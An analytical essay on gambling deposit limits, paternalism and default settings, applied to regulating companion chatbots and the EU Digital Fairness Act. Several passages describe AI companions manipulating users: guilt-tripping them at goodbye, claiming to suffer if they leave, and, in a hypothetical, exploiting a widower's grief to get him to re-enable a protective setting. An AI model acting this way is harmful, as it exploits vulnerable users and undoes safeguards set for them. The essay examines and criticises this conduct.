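In 2021, Germany introduced a deposit limit of €1,000 a month across all operators, to stop gamblers from avoiding limits by switching sites. In a survey of 1,000 customers of one slots site, analysed by Auer and Griffiths, 605 said they had reached the limit, and 253 of those said they had kept gambling. Only 48 named online operators that did not comply with the German rules, though not everyone said where they had played. But the site's records showed that only 76 of the 1,000 had ever deposited €1,000 in a month. Some of the others may have reached the limit by using several sites, or confused it with the personal limit that every customer had to choose. This mismatch is also a reason for caution about the Norwegian and Swedish surveys, which relied on self-reports too.

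### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Since 31 October 2025, gambling companies in Britain have had to ask new customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit, according to *Changes to customer-led tools* (Williams, 2025). Setting a limit must be the default. Customers can decline, but must confirm that choice. They enter their own figure, and the company may not suggest one. Some evidence supports the ban on suggestions. Collerton and colleagues describe an earlier test in which lower suggested amounts reduced the average limit by 45%.

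The Finnish prompt before the first deposit is the closest test of the British scheme as a whole. It raised limit-setting from 6.5% to 38.8% and left losses unchanged. On this evidence, the British scheme should lead many more gamblers to set limits, but there is little reason yet to expect smaller losses.

Spain is imposing a limit instead. A decree of June 2026 will cap each person's total deposits across all the operators they use (BOE, 2026). From spring 2027, the default caps will be €700 a day, €1,750 a week and €3,300 every four weeks, according to *Spain pushes further towards centralisation with nationwide deposit limits* (Evans, 2026). This would close the gap that Swedish gamblers used, at least among licensed operators. But someone could still deposit nearly €43,000 a year under the default caps. In the Finnish trial, the median limit customers chose was about €50. A single national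 cap has to be high enough for people who can afford to gamble heavily, so it does little to protect someone who would be ruined by losing €500 a month.

Checks on individual finances are one way round this problem. Britain began phasing them in after July 2026. Once the scheme is fully running, net deposits of more than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days will trigger a check, with lower thresholds for people under 25 (Evans, 2026, *Gambling Commission confirms phased financial risk assessments launch*). *Financial risk assessments update* (Rhodes, 2026) explains that the check is meant to find high-spending customers in financial difficulty so that companies can support them. The check does not itself stop anyone gambling. The Netherlands has a statutory means test for online gamblers, and its regulator updated the guidance in July 2026 (Evans, 2026, *KSA tightens rules on online gambling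 deposit means testing*). These measures can be stricter with people who have less money, but they require companies to look into customers' finances.

Britain will require time and loss limits on new gambling machines in physical venues from June 2027, but existing machines are exempt (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*). The limits will therefore spread only as venues replace their machines.

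### Where the parallel with companion AI breaks down

The gambling evidence suggests that a companion app should ask users about limits when they join, before they become attached. But people who open a gambling account know they are about to gamble. If Raymond's assistant had asked him on the first day how many evenings a week he wanted to spend talking about his wife, the question would have made no sense to him.

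Money is also much easier to measure than attachment, but British operators still used "deposit limit" to mean different things, and the regulator had to define it in the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* (2025). A gross deposit limit applies to all payments into the account, a net deposit limit to payments minus withdrawals, and a loss limit to stakes minus winnings. A customer who deposits £100, withdraws £60 and deposits the £60 again has used £160 of a gross limit but only £100 of a net one.

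Once the regulator has chosen a definition, any gambling site can apply it, but attachment has no comparable unit. A chatbot company can count minutes or messages, but an hour Raymond spends on pension letters looks the same as an hour he spends grieving. Losing money is a large part of gambling's harm, whereas time with a chatbot is at most a sign of harm. Capping payments would not help much either, because a flat monthly subscription costs a dependent user the same as a casual one.

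Spain and Germany can add up a person's deposits only because licensed gambling sites know who their customers are. The Finnish site required a personal identification number at registration. Callum joined his companion app with a false birth year, and nothing stops him from opening a second account or using a different app when he reaches a limit. A shared cap on chatbot use would require every user to identify themselves to every chatbot, which would be a serious loss for people who confide in a chatbot because it feels private.

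However, displacement might be weaker for companions than for gambling, because a companion that remembers two years of conversations is harder to replace than a slot machine. Joanne would probably wait until morning rather than start again with a new one. But the experiment by Hwang and colleagues suggests that some of the attachment can carry over to another chatbot within weeks. Nobody appears to have tested what users do when their companion becomes unavailable for the night.

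The greatest difference is what happens when the limit takes effect. A deposit limit may frustrate a gambler, but it stops them from losing more money. A companion user loses contact with someone they feel close to, perhaps in the middle of a bad night. The grief of Replika's users and the sadness in the last week of the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggest that this loss can hurt. Self-exclusion carries over least well. A gambler may be relieved to spend five years away from slot machines, but if Raymond's assistant suddenly refused to talk to him, he would suffer his second loss in a year.

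## When protecting people who have not asked is justified

Norway caps the monthly losses of every customer of its state gambling operator, including those who could afford to lose more and would rather decide for themselves. Philosophers call this paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes the person will be better off.

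Limits that people ask for are therefore not paternalistic. If Raymond, the recent widower, tells his assistant to stop chatting at eleven, the company does not disrespect him by enforcing that limit, even on a night when he resents it. The dispute is about whether to set limits for people who never ask for them.

### Voluntary and involuntary choices

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use compulsion against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." He thought a person's own good was a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to force him. Mill did not extend this freedom to children, so it doesn't apply to Callum, who is 15.

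Mill also described a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him in time. A soft paternalist would grab him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back even then.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that several things can make a choice less voluntary. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* lists them: coercion, a factual mistake that matters to the decision, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, bad reasoning, and lack of careful thought. Hardly any choice is free of all of these, so Feinberg asked whether a choice is voluntary enough, and set a higher standard when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse.

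By this standard, a company may interrupt a user who is planning suicide, because the harm is irreversible and the user is probably not thinking clearly. Joanne's position is very different. She has called a chatbot her partner for two years, but she knows that it is software, has had plenty of time to reflect, and could stop at any time. Raymond's case is less clear, because he is grieving and hasn't noticed that he is becoming attached. A soft paternalist could tell him what is happening and perhaps make him pause, but would have to let him continue if he understood and still wanted to.

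The prospect of later regret would not change Feinberg's answer. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking to be stylish, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, the choice belongs to the young smoker. A prediction that Joanne will be sorry at 60 is therefore no reason to overrule her at 41, though it may be a good reason to talk to her.

Arneson thinks that completely banning hard paternalism is fanatical. A seat-belt law and a theocracy both restrict people for their own good, but the seat-belt law takes away very little freedom and can save a life. He is right that the size of the interference matters. This helps to justify briefly interrupting Joanne's evening much more than it helps to justify taking away her partner, which would be a major interference to prevent a harm that nobody has shown.

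Feinberg's absolute rule applied only to criminal law, and he accepted taxes meant partly to discourage smoking. Nobody is proposing to prosecute Joanne, but a ban on selling romantic chatbots would still be paternalistic towards her, even though it would restrict only the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that if smokers know and accept the risks, a ban on manufacturing cigarettes overrides their choice as well as the manufacturer's.

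### The argument for nudging

Many protections proposed for chatbot users are gentler than a ban. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended such measures in their book *Nudge* (2008). They call their view libertarian paternalism because it steers people towards what is good for them but leaves them free to choose something else. A nudge changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing what it costs.

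Their argument has four steps:

1. People make predictable mistakes, such as putting off joining a pension plan that they want to join.
2. Some arrangement of their choices is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level.
3. Whoever arranges the choices should therefore pick the arrangement that makes people "better off, as judged by themselves".
4. People must be able to opt out cheaply, because they may have good reasons to.

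The argument might apply to a companion app as follows. Many users stay up later than they mean to. The app must either send messages after midnight or not. So the company should leave these messages off by default and let anyone who wants them turn them on. Critics have challenged every step of this argument.

### Whether mistakes reveal what people want

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, accept for the sake of argument that people behave inconsistently, but deny that a policymaker can infer from this what people really want. Suppose a man prefers $100 in two years to $85 in one year, but after a year has passed, he takes the $85 instead of waiting another year for the $100. One of these choices may be a mistake, but we can't tell which from the inconsistency alone.

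Economists who support intervention usually favour the more patient choice. Rizzo and Whitman reply that people can also be too patient, and cite research in which guilt about indulgence faded over the years while regret about missed pleasures grew.

Raymond has a similar conflict. In the afternoon he intends to talk to the assistant less, but at eleven at night he wants to talk. He is calmer in the afternoon, but at night he knows better how lonely the house is. The embarrassment he feels the next morning does not prove that his afternoon intention is right because, as Rizzo and Whitman point out, guilt is a passing emotional state too.

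They also doubt that outsiders can do better. In one study they describe, people got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they had bought themselves than from gifts their friends and relatives had chosen. A regulator knows far less about Raymond than his family does. But the study mostly covered familiar goods like sweaters and books. People have much less practice at judging how a long conversation with a chatbot will affect them, so the study probably overstates how well they would choose for themselves in that case.

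Nudging is easiest to justify for people who admit that they have a problem. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% said they had a self-control problem. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, the economist Robert Sugden (2017) objects that the question covered any problem, large or small, and opened by telling people that many others believe they have such a problem themselves.

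Sugden would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. He mentions a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. Rizzo and Whitman also trust actions more than words. They accept that a man has a self-control problem if he takes a different route home to avoid a bar, but they give little weight to his saying that he drinks too much.

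These tests are too strict, because someone who wants to cut down but never gets round to it will not press a panic button either. But Sugden, Rizzo and Whitman are right that people give up nothing by saying yes in a survey. A better test would be to ask people at a calm moment and make accepting a limit as easy as refusing it. The Australian rule that made betting customers set a deposit limit or decline one came close to this.

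### Who arranges the choices

Somebody has to choose a chatbot's tone before anyone uses it, but this doesn't show that the government should. Optional measures, such as warning campaigns, need a separate defence.

If people make mistakes when they shop, they also make them when they vote and when they work for a regulator. Glaeser argues in *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006) that government's mistakes are likely to be worse. An official has less to lose from a bad decision than the person it affects. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the question. And companies can persuade a few officials more cheaply than millions of customers. The American health sector spent $209 million on lobbying in 2000, while the drug company Pfizer alone spent $2.96 billion on advertising in one year. Glaeser acknowledges that these totals do not measure the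 cost of persuading one more person.

He also objects to gentle measures in particular, because the public can see a ban or a tax but cannot easily monitor how officials use persuasion. Campaigns can also make people despise those who carry on with the behaviour, and they build support for bans. The teenagers who already associate their reliance on chatbots with stigma might hide it more carefully after a campaign about AI addicts. This is a good argument against shaming users, but a weak one against quietly changing how a chatbot says goodbye.

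Glaeser compares the individual with the government. Chatbots involve a third party, the company, which has already arranged the choices and may earn more when users stay longer than they intended. His theory implies that this is dangerous, because he expects more errors where somebody profits from causing them. But he suggests keeping government out of areas where such interests are strong, since they will also try to influence the rules. AI companies certainly have the money to do this, but they would still arrange users' choices if the government stayed out.

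Even Glaeser accepts paternalism where there is strong evidence of self-harm, as with suicide and particularly dangerous drugs. He also favours small experiments and policies close to ones already tried. On his view, there is a reasonable case for interrupting conversations about suicide, and a much weaker one for a national rule on how affectionate a chatbot may be.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

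The phrase "as judged by themselves" is meant to stop paternalists from imposing their own tastes. It works well for people who already know what they want. In one of Sunstein's examples, Luke, who has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, is glad that his doctor sends him reminders. In another, Ted, who has failed to give up smoking, finally quits because of the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets, and is glad too. Raymond would be in Ted's position if he wanted to cut down his late-night chats and a default helped him do it.

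The test is less useful when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines that an employer enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and does not want to switch. If her employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one just as much. Both plans pass the test. Sunstein concedes that choosing between them then requires looking directly at Mary's welfare, or at what informed people select when they choose actively. He maintains that the test is still useful because it rules out any plan that Mary would end up disliking.

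Sugden thinks the problem is more fundamental, because people's judgements can change again after the nudge. In an example he takes from Sunstein, a doctor stresses the benefits of an operation, and his patient Thomas agrees to it. Shortly before the surgery, Thomas reads a website that stresses the risks, and wishes he had refused. If Thomas's judgement depends on how the facts are presented, the doctor cannot use it to decide how he should present them.

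Nudgers could answer that one of these judgements is closer to what Thomas would want if he made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this pictures a perfectly rational person trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, which they argue is psychologically and philosophically problematic. Sunstein replies that in many ordinary cases bias or a lack of information does stop people from getting what they already want. Both can be right, since Luke plainly wants to take his pills and Thomas may have no settled view.

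New chatbot users are often more like Thomas or Mary than like Luke. Some would grow fond of a warm chatbot if they started with one, but would be happy with a cooler one if they had started with that. User satisfaction therefore can't justify a company in making the chatbot warm or a regulator in making it cool. They would need evidence about something else, such as sleep or time with friends. A company could also follow Sunstein's suggestion of watching informed, active choosers by explaining both versions to new users and recording which they pick. People who choose carefully may differ from those who never open the settings, but their choices would be better evidence than a satisfaction score.

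### Whether people must be able to opt out

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks libertarian paternalists do not go far enough. In *Against Autonomy*, she argues that government would often serve our own goals better by preventing us from acting on our decisions. In her summary of the argument (2012), she points to people who smoke despite education and incentives to stop, and who wish they had never started. Sunstein explains in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that Conly would allow coercion when its benefits exceed its costs.

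Conly's argument is most convincing for a user who switches off a midnight limit every night and regrets it every morning. For this person, an easy exit defeats the purpose of the limit. But people's goals can also conflict. Joanne may want the chatbot now and a human partner eventually. Conly can say that a ban serves goals Joanne already has, but it would still replace Joanne's ranking of those goals with someone else's.

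Sunstein gives another reason to let people opt out of a nudge: they may know something about their lives that its designer does not. He still supports some mandates, such as seat-belt laws, when the evidence is very strong, so his disagreement with Conly is partly about how strong the evidence must be to justify coercion. The evidence on companion chatbots is far weaker than that on seat belts, and the existing trials found little average harm from a few minutes of use a day, which favours letting adults like Joanne opt out.

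According to Brown and Pepper (2024) in *The Uncontrollable Mortality Risk Hypothesis*, the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein complain that researchers and policymakers have concentrated on changing individuals' behaviour when they should have been changing the system around them. Gentle measures aimed at individuals can also weaken support for stronger, systemic ones. In one study, people who learned about the option of nudging households towards green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax.

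A break reminder could similarly make legislators less interested in how a chatbot company makes its money. The green-energy result may not apply to chatbots, and a government could use both kinds of measure. Still, the TikTok manager who described a time-limit feature as a way to improve public trust evidently saw its political value. Legislators should be wary when a company offers a reminder as a substitute for a rule.

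### Adding up gains and losses

In *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues propose a standard that many opponents of paternalism might accept. They call it asymmetric paternalism, meaning regulation that greatly helps people who make errors while costing everyone else little or nothing. A rule passes if

p × B − (1 − p) × C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of consumers who make the error, B is the benefit to each of them, and C is the cost to each of the others. I is the cost of putting the rule into effect, and ΔΠ is the change in companies' profits, both averaged over all consumers.

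Suppose that a companion app has 1,000 users and that a late-night limit benefits 50 of them by 200 points each. The other 950 lose 5 points each through inconvenience. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores profits and the cost of implementation. The gains total 10,000 points and the losses 4,750, so the limit does more good than harm. It would do more harm than good if the 950 lost more than about 10.5 points each.

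The result also depends on who counts as making an error. Suppose 20 of the 50 heavy users are like Joanne and lose 100 points each when the limit cuts off their evening use.

| Invented case, per 1,000 users | Total gains | Total losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gain 200 each, 950 lose 5 each | 10,000 | 4,750 | +5,250 |
| 50 gain 200 each, 950 lose 11 each | 10,000 | 10,450 | −450 |
| 30 gain 200 each, 20 lose 100 each, 950 lose 5 each | 6,000 | 6,750 | −750 |
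| As in the row above, but the 20 opt out at a cost of 1 each | 6,000 | 4,770 | +1,230 |

Counting 20 contented people as mistaken would make a rule that does net harm seem to do a lot of good. In the last row, the rule does more good than harm because people can easily opt out, provided that the 30 people it helps do not opt out too.

The share of users at risk matters just as much. Suppose a rule helped only the 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users whom OpenAI flags for heightened attachment, by 200 points each. It would do more harm than good if the other users lost more than 0.3 points each. If it instead helped 10.5% of users, the share of donated companion chats in which Nguyen and colleagues saw harm, the others could lose up to about 23 points each before the harm outweighed the benefit. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a rule could be worthwhile on a companion app and a mistake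 on a general assistant.

Rizzo and Whitman would object that nobody knows these values and that they vary from person to person. This is a serious problem for any rule that only narrowly passes the formula's test. It matters less for a rule that barely burdens other users, because even a small benefit is then enough to justify it. The formula is most useful for finding such rules and for identifying the assumptions behind the others.

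Its treatment of profits is also open to question. If a user pays for a subscription because her companion begged her to, the money she would save under a rule against begging counts as a benefit and the company's lost revenue counts as a cost, so the two cancel out. That makes sense if the sale was fair, but it is much less clear that the loss should count against the rule if the company got the money by wronging her.

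### Whether Joanne's contentment counts

Anyone who claims that Joanne is making an error has to say what the error is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects the means people use to reach their goals, from strong paternalism, which overrides the goals themselves. Weak paternalism doesn't justify interfering with Joanne, because she isn't wrong about the facts and doesn't keep failing to do what she intends to do.

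A critic could answer that her goals are not really her own. Two years ago she might have laughed at the idea of a chatbot partner, and using the product has since made her want one. On this view, her contentment shows only that the product succeeded in changing what she wants.

But the same reasoning would discredit successful nudges. Sunstein describes a driver, Jonathan, who liked talking on his phone at the wheel until vivid warnings changed his mind, and who is now glad he stopped. If Jonathan's approval shows that the warnings made him better off, Joanne's approval seems to show the same about her chatbot. Sunstein admits that this kind of success isn't entirely comforting, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*: "He loved Big Brother". He still considers people's later approval highly relevant to how well their lives are going for them.

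We can defend Jonathan's case without relying on his approval, because phoning while driving kills people. We have no comparable fact about Joanne's chatbot. Her approval is good evidence that she is content, but it can't show that she is better off than she would have been without the chatbot. Similarly, Mary would have approved of either health plan. If a regulator made Joanne's chatbot colder and she was happy with her new hobbies a year later, her happiness wouldn't prove the regulator right either.

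The origin of her attachment cannot be enough to disqualify it either. Many religious people believe because their parents raised them to. People in long marriages want things they would never have wanted if they had married someone else. Mill wrote that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", and nobody could meet that standard if it required wishes free of outside influence.

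How the influence works and whether the person can reject it matter more than the company's profit motive. Churches also ask for donations, and some suitors are after money. Would Joanne keep her chatbot if she learned exactly how the company had encouraged her attachment? And could she leave without the chatbot pressuring her through fear or guilt?

Some human relationships fail this test. A husband who threatens to kill himself whenever his wife mentions leaving gives her a bad reason to stay. A religious group does the same to its members when it makes their families shun anyone who quits. Most marriages and congregations pass, and some chatbots would too, so under this test love for a machine is not suspect in itself.

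Joanne can partly answer it already, since she has read the warnings. She may not know whether her provider trained the chatbot to keep her talking. If she found out and decided to keep using it, her judgement would deserve as much respect as most people's judgement about whom they love. Her attachment might be too strong for any information to change, but people often say this about others' attachment to partners they consider unsuitable, so a critic would need evidence from her life, such as lost sleep or neglected friends. Joanne has a job and sees her friends.

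### What manipulation adds

The provider may still be wronging her. If it uses guilt to keep her in a conversation, she has a complaint about how it treats her, even if the extra ten minutes do her no harm. Someone who learns that a friend lied to them has the same kind of complaint, even if the lie turned out well.

A rule against manipulation therefore doesn't have to be paternalistic, because its supporters can justify it without claiming to know what is good for Joanne. Opponents of paternalism have particular reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers who follow Kant object to paternalism because it fails to respect people's capacity to reason, and that they reject lying and force anyway. If the state may not bypass Joanne's judgement for her own good, a company has even less right to do so for profit.

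Manipulation is hard to define, but roughly it means influencing people through something other than reasons they could weigh, such as guilt, false urgency or a hidden aim. An AI companion that says it will suffer if the user leaves fits this description. Ordinary warmth doesn't, because a pleasant conversation is a good reason to come back.

One possible test is whether the influence still works once people know about it. The persuasive chatbot tested by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would fail this test, since it lost about half its effect once people saw its instructions. But some manipulation works even when people notice it. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people who stayed after a companion pleaded with them as they said goodbye were sometimes angry at it, so at least some of them seem to have noticed the pressure. Disclosure alone would therefore not excuse a company whose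 chatbot guilt-trips its users.

Consent is a better excuse. As Arneson explains, Feinberg accepted the legal maxim that a person who consents to something is not wronged by it. If Joanne asks for a jealous character, its jealousy is part of a story she has chosen, but that choice does not mean she has agreed to let the company use the jealousy to sell her a more expensive subscription. A rule could allow the jealous character and forbid the sales tactic, and she would lose very little.

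A company may be excused for the first pleading message if the model picked up the behavior in training and nobody intended it. Lack of intent is a poor excuse once the company has seen such messages in its records and continues to profit from them.

The argument does not cover every case. Raymond's assistant may never plead with him, and he may become attached simply because it is patient and available at any hour. Nobody would then have manipulated him, so the case for stepping in would have to rest on his welfare and on how well he understands what is happening. Those grounds return us to Feinberg's test, and they support telling Raymond what is happening more readily than stopping him.

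Proof of manipulation would not justify taking Joanne's companion away either, because she would suffer the loss for something the company did. The company should stop the manipulation, tell her about it, and let her decide whether she still wants the relationship.

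## Default settings and off switches

A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing, so it can protect people who would never read a warning or open a menu. If a company ships its assistant with evening messages turned off, users won't receive them, even if they never suspect that anything is wrong. The protection ends if they turn the messages on, which the company may want them to do.

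### Why people keep the default

People keep defaults partly out of inertia, since changing a setting takes time and thought that most would rather spend on something else. Many also take the default as advice, assuming that whoever chose it knew what suits most users.

Loss aversion also strengthens the effect of defaults. People mind losing something more than they value gaining it, and the default determines which option feels like a loss. Raymond will feel deprived if his assistant stops remembering his conversations after months of doing so, but he probably won't miss this feature if he never had it. A protective default therefore works best from the first day.

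*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies covering 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. Defaults worked better when people could take them as a recommendation or felt that they already had the default option. They also worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

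A default can have less effect if it is set too far from what people want. In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) found that lowering the default office temperature by 1°C in winter reduced the temperatures people chose by more than lowering it by 2°C did, presumably because people who felt cold turned the thermostat up. Similarly, users might change the settings if an assistant suddenly became distant, but might leave them alone if it only stopped saying it missed them.

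### How much of the effect is real

Journals prefer striking results, so studies that find nothing often stay unpublished, and the average published effect is too high. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds. They found signs of this bias but judged it moderate. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data using statistical models that adjust for the missing results, and found almost no average effect.

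| Analysis | What it covers | Average effect (standard deviations) | Share choosing an option that 50% would otherwise choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 | 75% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Defaults | 0.62 | 73% |
| Mertens and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 67% |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges, adjusted for bias | 0.04 | 52% |

(The last column is a conversion that assumes people's leanings follow a bell curve.)

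This dispute weakens the case for nudges in general more than the case for defaults. An average across reminders, labels and defaults describes none of them well. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied a lot, so some nudges may work even if the average effect is close to zero.

Some of the evidence on defaults is unaffected by publication bias among small studies. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among people hired shortly before the change. Companies plainly believe in defaults too. Although users can change their default search engine in under a minute, Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default on other companies' phones and browsers, according to the federal court that ruled against it in 2024.

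However, people can keep a default without benefiting from it. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine American pension plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, largely because people changed jobs and withdrew the money. Similarly, the Finnish gambling trial produced many more deposit limits but no detectable change in losses.

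### Whom defaults move most

Leaflets and settings menus tend to help people who are already well informed. But in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) found that defaults and other nudges had more effect on people with lower socioeconomic status, less financial knowledge or weaker numeracy. This pattern appeared in several experiments and in data on real retirement decisions. Nudges narrowed the gap between these people and everyone else when they favoured the better option, and widened it when they favoured the worse one.

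This is the best available reason to expect protective defaults to reach users who do not seek protection. It also means a default chosen to keep people talking will probably do the most harm to those who understand it least. Raymond fits this pattern fairly well, since he knows little about how chatbots build attachment. Callum, the lonely 15-year-old, may know his app's settings better than any adult around him, so his knowledge gives no reason to expect him to leave a default in place.

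### The overdraft default

In *When Nudges Fail*, the legal scholar Lauren Willis (2013) describes a protective default that failed the people who most needed it. American banks let customers overspend with a debit card and charged them a fee each time. In 2010, the Federal Reserve barred banks from charging these fees on one-off card purchases and cash withdrawals unless the customer had opted in. If a customer did nothing, the bank would decline the transaction without charging a fee.

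Banks had a lot of fee revenue to lose. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2017), in *Data Point: Frequent Overdrafters*, found that customers who overdrew more than ten times a year held 9% of accounts and paid 79% of overdraft and bounced-payment fees. A bank that persuaded these customers could keep most of that revenue even if it persuaded almost no one else.

Willis shows how banks weakened or reversed each of the effects that normally keep people in a default. They made it quick to opt in to overdraft cover, so inertia no longer held people back. They presented the cover as their recommendation. Existing customers already had it, so banks could describe the new default as a loss, and one warned that debit cards might not work the same way any more. The customers who overdrew most were especially likely to opt in.

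Some customers who opted in to overdraft coverage may have wanted it, because a declined card can leave a person stranded. But preference is unlikely to fully explain the opt-in rate at TCF National Bank. In a 2017 lawsuit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alleged that the bank had tricked customers into opting in, and that about 66% of them had done so, more than triple the rate at other banks. The bank later settled.

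At most banks, the default held for most customers, and a regulator who looked only at the share who kept it would have called it a success. Willis concludes that a default is unlikely to hold when a company opposes it and has access to the consumer, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. This fits the findings of Mrkva and colleagues, because whoever speaks last to people who know little about a choice can easily steer them.

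### A product that can argue against its own default

Banks had to write to their customers or wait for them at the counter, whereas a chatbot talks to an attached user every evening and learns what matters to them. Suppose Raymond mentions that his late wife's birthday is next week. The assistant replies that it would love to remember the date next year, but its memory is off, and he can turn it on just by asking. The reply is true and sounds kind, but it uses his grief to persuade him to change the setting when he is unlikely to refuse.

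A model trained to please people may offer them a feature that somebody switched off to protect them, even if the company didn't plan this.

The evidence that such appeals would work is indirect. The goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues and the fundraising study by Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI can sway people, but neither involved changing a setting. An attached user might be easier to persuade than the participants, or might have switched the feature on long before the chatbot mentioned it.

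Chatbots also weaken defaults in a way that banks could not, because users can change a chatbot's behavior by asking, without opening a settings menu. If Raymond asks his chatbot to talk more the way his wife did, he may undo a default against simulated affection without realizing it. A law that regulates only menu settings would not cover such a request.

### Making a default harder to undo

In *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls the rules for leaving a default "altering rules". They range from strict rules that make people prove they intend to leave to lax ones that require only a simple indication.

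A delay is the simplest strict rule. Raymond could turn a feature off at once, but turning it on would take effect only the next morning. Gambling sites already make customers wait a week or two for looser limits, and many do wait, so a delay will not stop someone who is determined. It works better against a decision made late at night in the middle of a conversation. Joanne, who wants her chatbot partner to be affectionate, would have to wait only one evening.

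People look for advice in the wording of a setting. "Allow the assistant to message you first?", with equally prominent buttons for yes and no, is close to neutral, unlike "Stay close to your companion". If the regulator sets the wording, the company can't test many versions and keep the one that gets the most people to agree.

Apple's tracking prompt is an example of a company losing control over how its users are asked for consent. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps. Apple designs the prompt, and the app's maker can add only a short explanation. Meta strongly opposed the default but could not persuade enough users to change it, and told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Few people like being tracked, whereas attached users are fond of their AI companions, so the comparison has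 limits.

Neutral wording on a chatbot's settings page is of little use if the conversation beforehand was persuasive. A ban on persuasion would stop the chatbot from bringing up a protective setting itself. If the user asked about the setting, the chatbot would give a fixed explanation and a link to a page outside the conversation. Regulators could test compliance as De Freitas and colleagues audited goodbyes, by having another model play a lonely user and counting how often the chatbot brings up the setting.

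Such a ban would be harder to defend in the United States, where the Constitution protects much of what companies say to their customers. Willis cites constitutional constraints as one reason gentle regulation is unlikely to keep a default in place when companies oppose it. She thinks such defaults need substantive rules behind them. For an AI companion, that would mean limits on what it may do even after the user switches a feature on.

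### What Article 17 would require

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act relies more on switches than on defaults. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal for children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), an account of the leaked draft by the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, describes these interactions as ones in which an AI system simulates a personal relationship to encourage people to keep using it. The draft also included notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. Companies would have to let adults turn these features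 off.

A companion that tells its user it gets lonely would clearly fit this description, but Raymond's assistant might not. It is patient and kind, but its provider could say that it is helping him rather than simulating a relationship, and that nobody designed its kindness to prolong his evening conversations. If the rule depends on that purpose, most people who use general assistants for company may not get an off switch.

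For services open to minors, the KIDS Act would go further and require providers to avoid simulated relationships that are likely to create emotional dependence (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Callum's false birth year could leave him with the adult version of the protection, a switch he doesn't want to use.

The obligation would be easy to enforce against a company that offers no switch. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, any breach of the proposal's digital fairness rules would count as unfair in itself, so a regulator would not have to show how the average consumer reacted. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements widespread across the EU. Sibony and colleagues add that the Commission could update Article 17 through delegated acts, which is faster than passing a new law. That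 would help if companies replaced a listed feature with one that had the same effect.

Article 29 may matter more for chatbots. Sibony and colleagues summarise it as banning any conduct that undermines compliance with these rules, including through interface design. A chatbot that talks its user out of using the off switch arguably does this. The company could reply that it provided a working switch and the user changed his mind. The outcome would then depend on whether a court counted the model's words as the company's conduct.

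Even with perfect enforcement, Article 17 would mostly help people who go looking for the switch, and Raymond sees no reason to.

### Why the features stay on

According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered a stronger rule, disabling attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected it in its impact assessment partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

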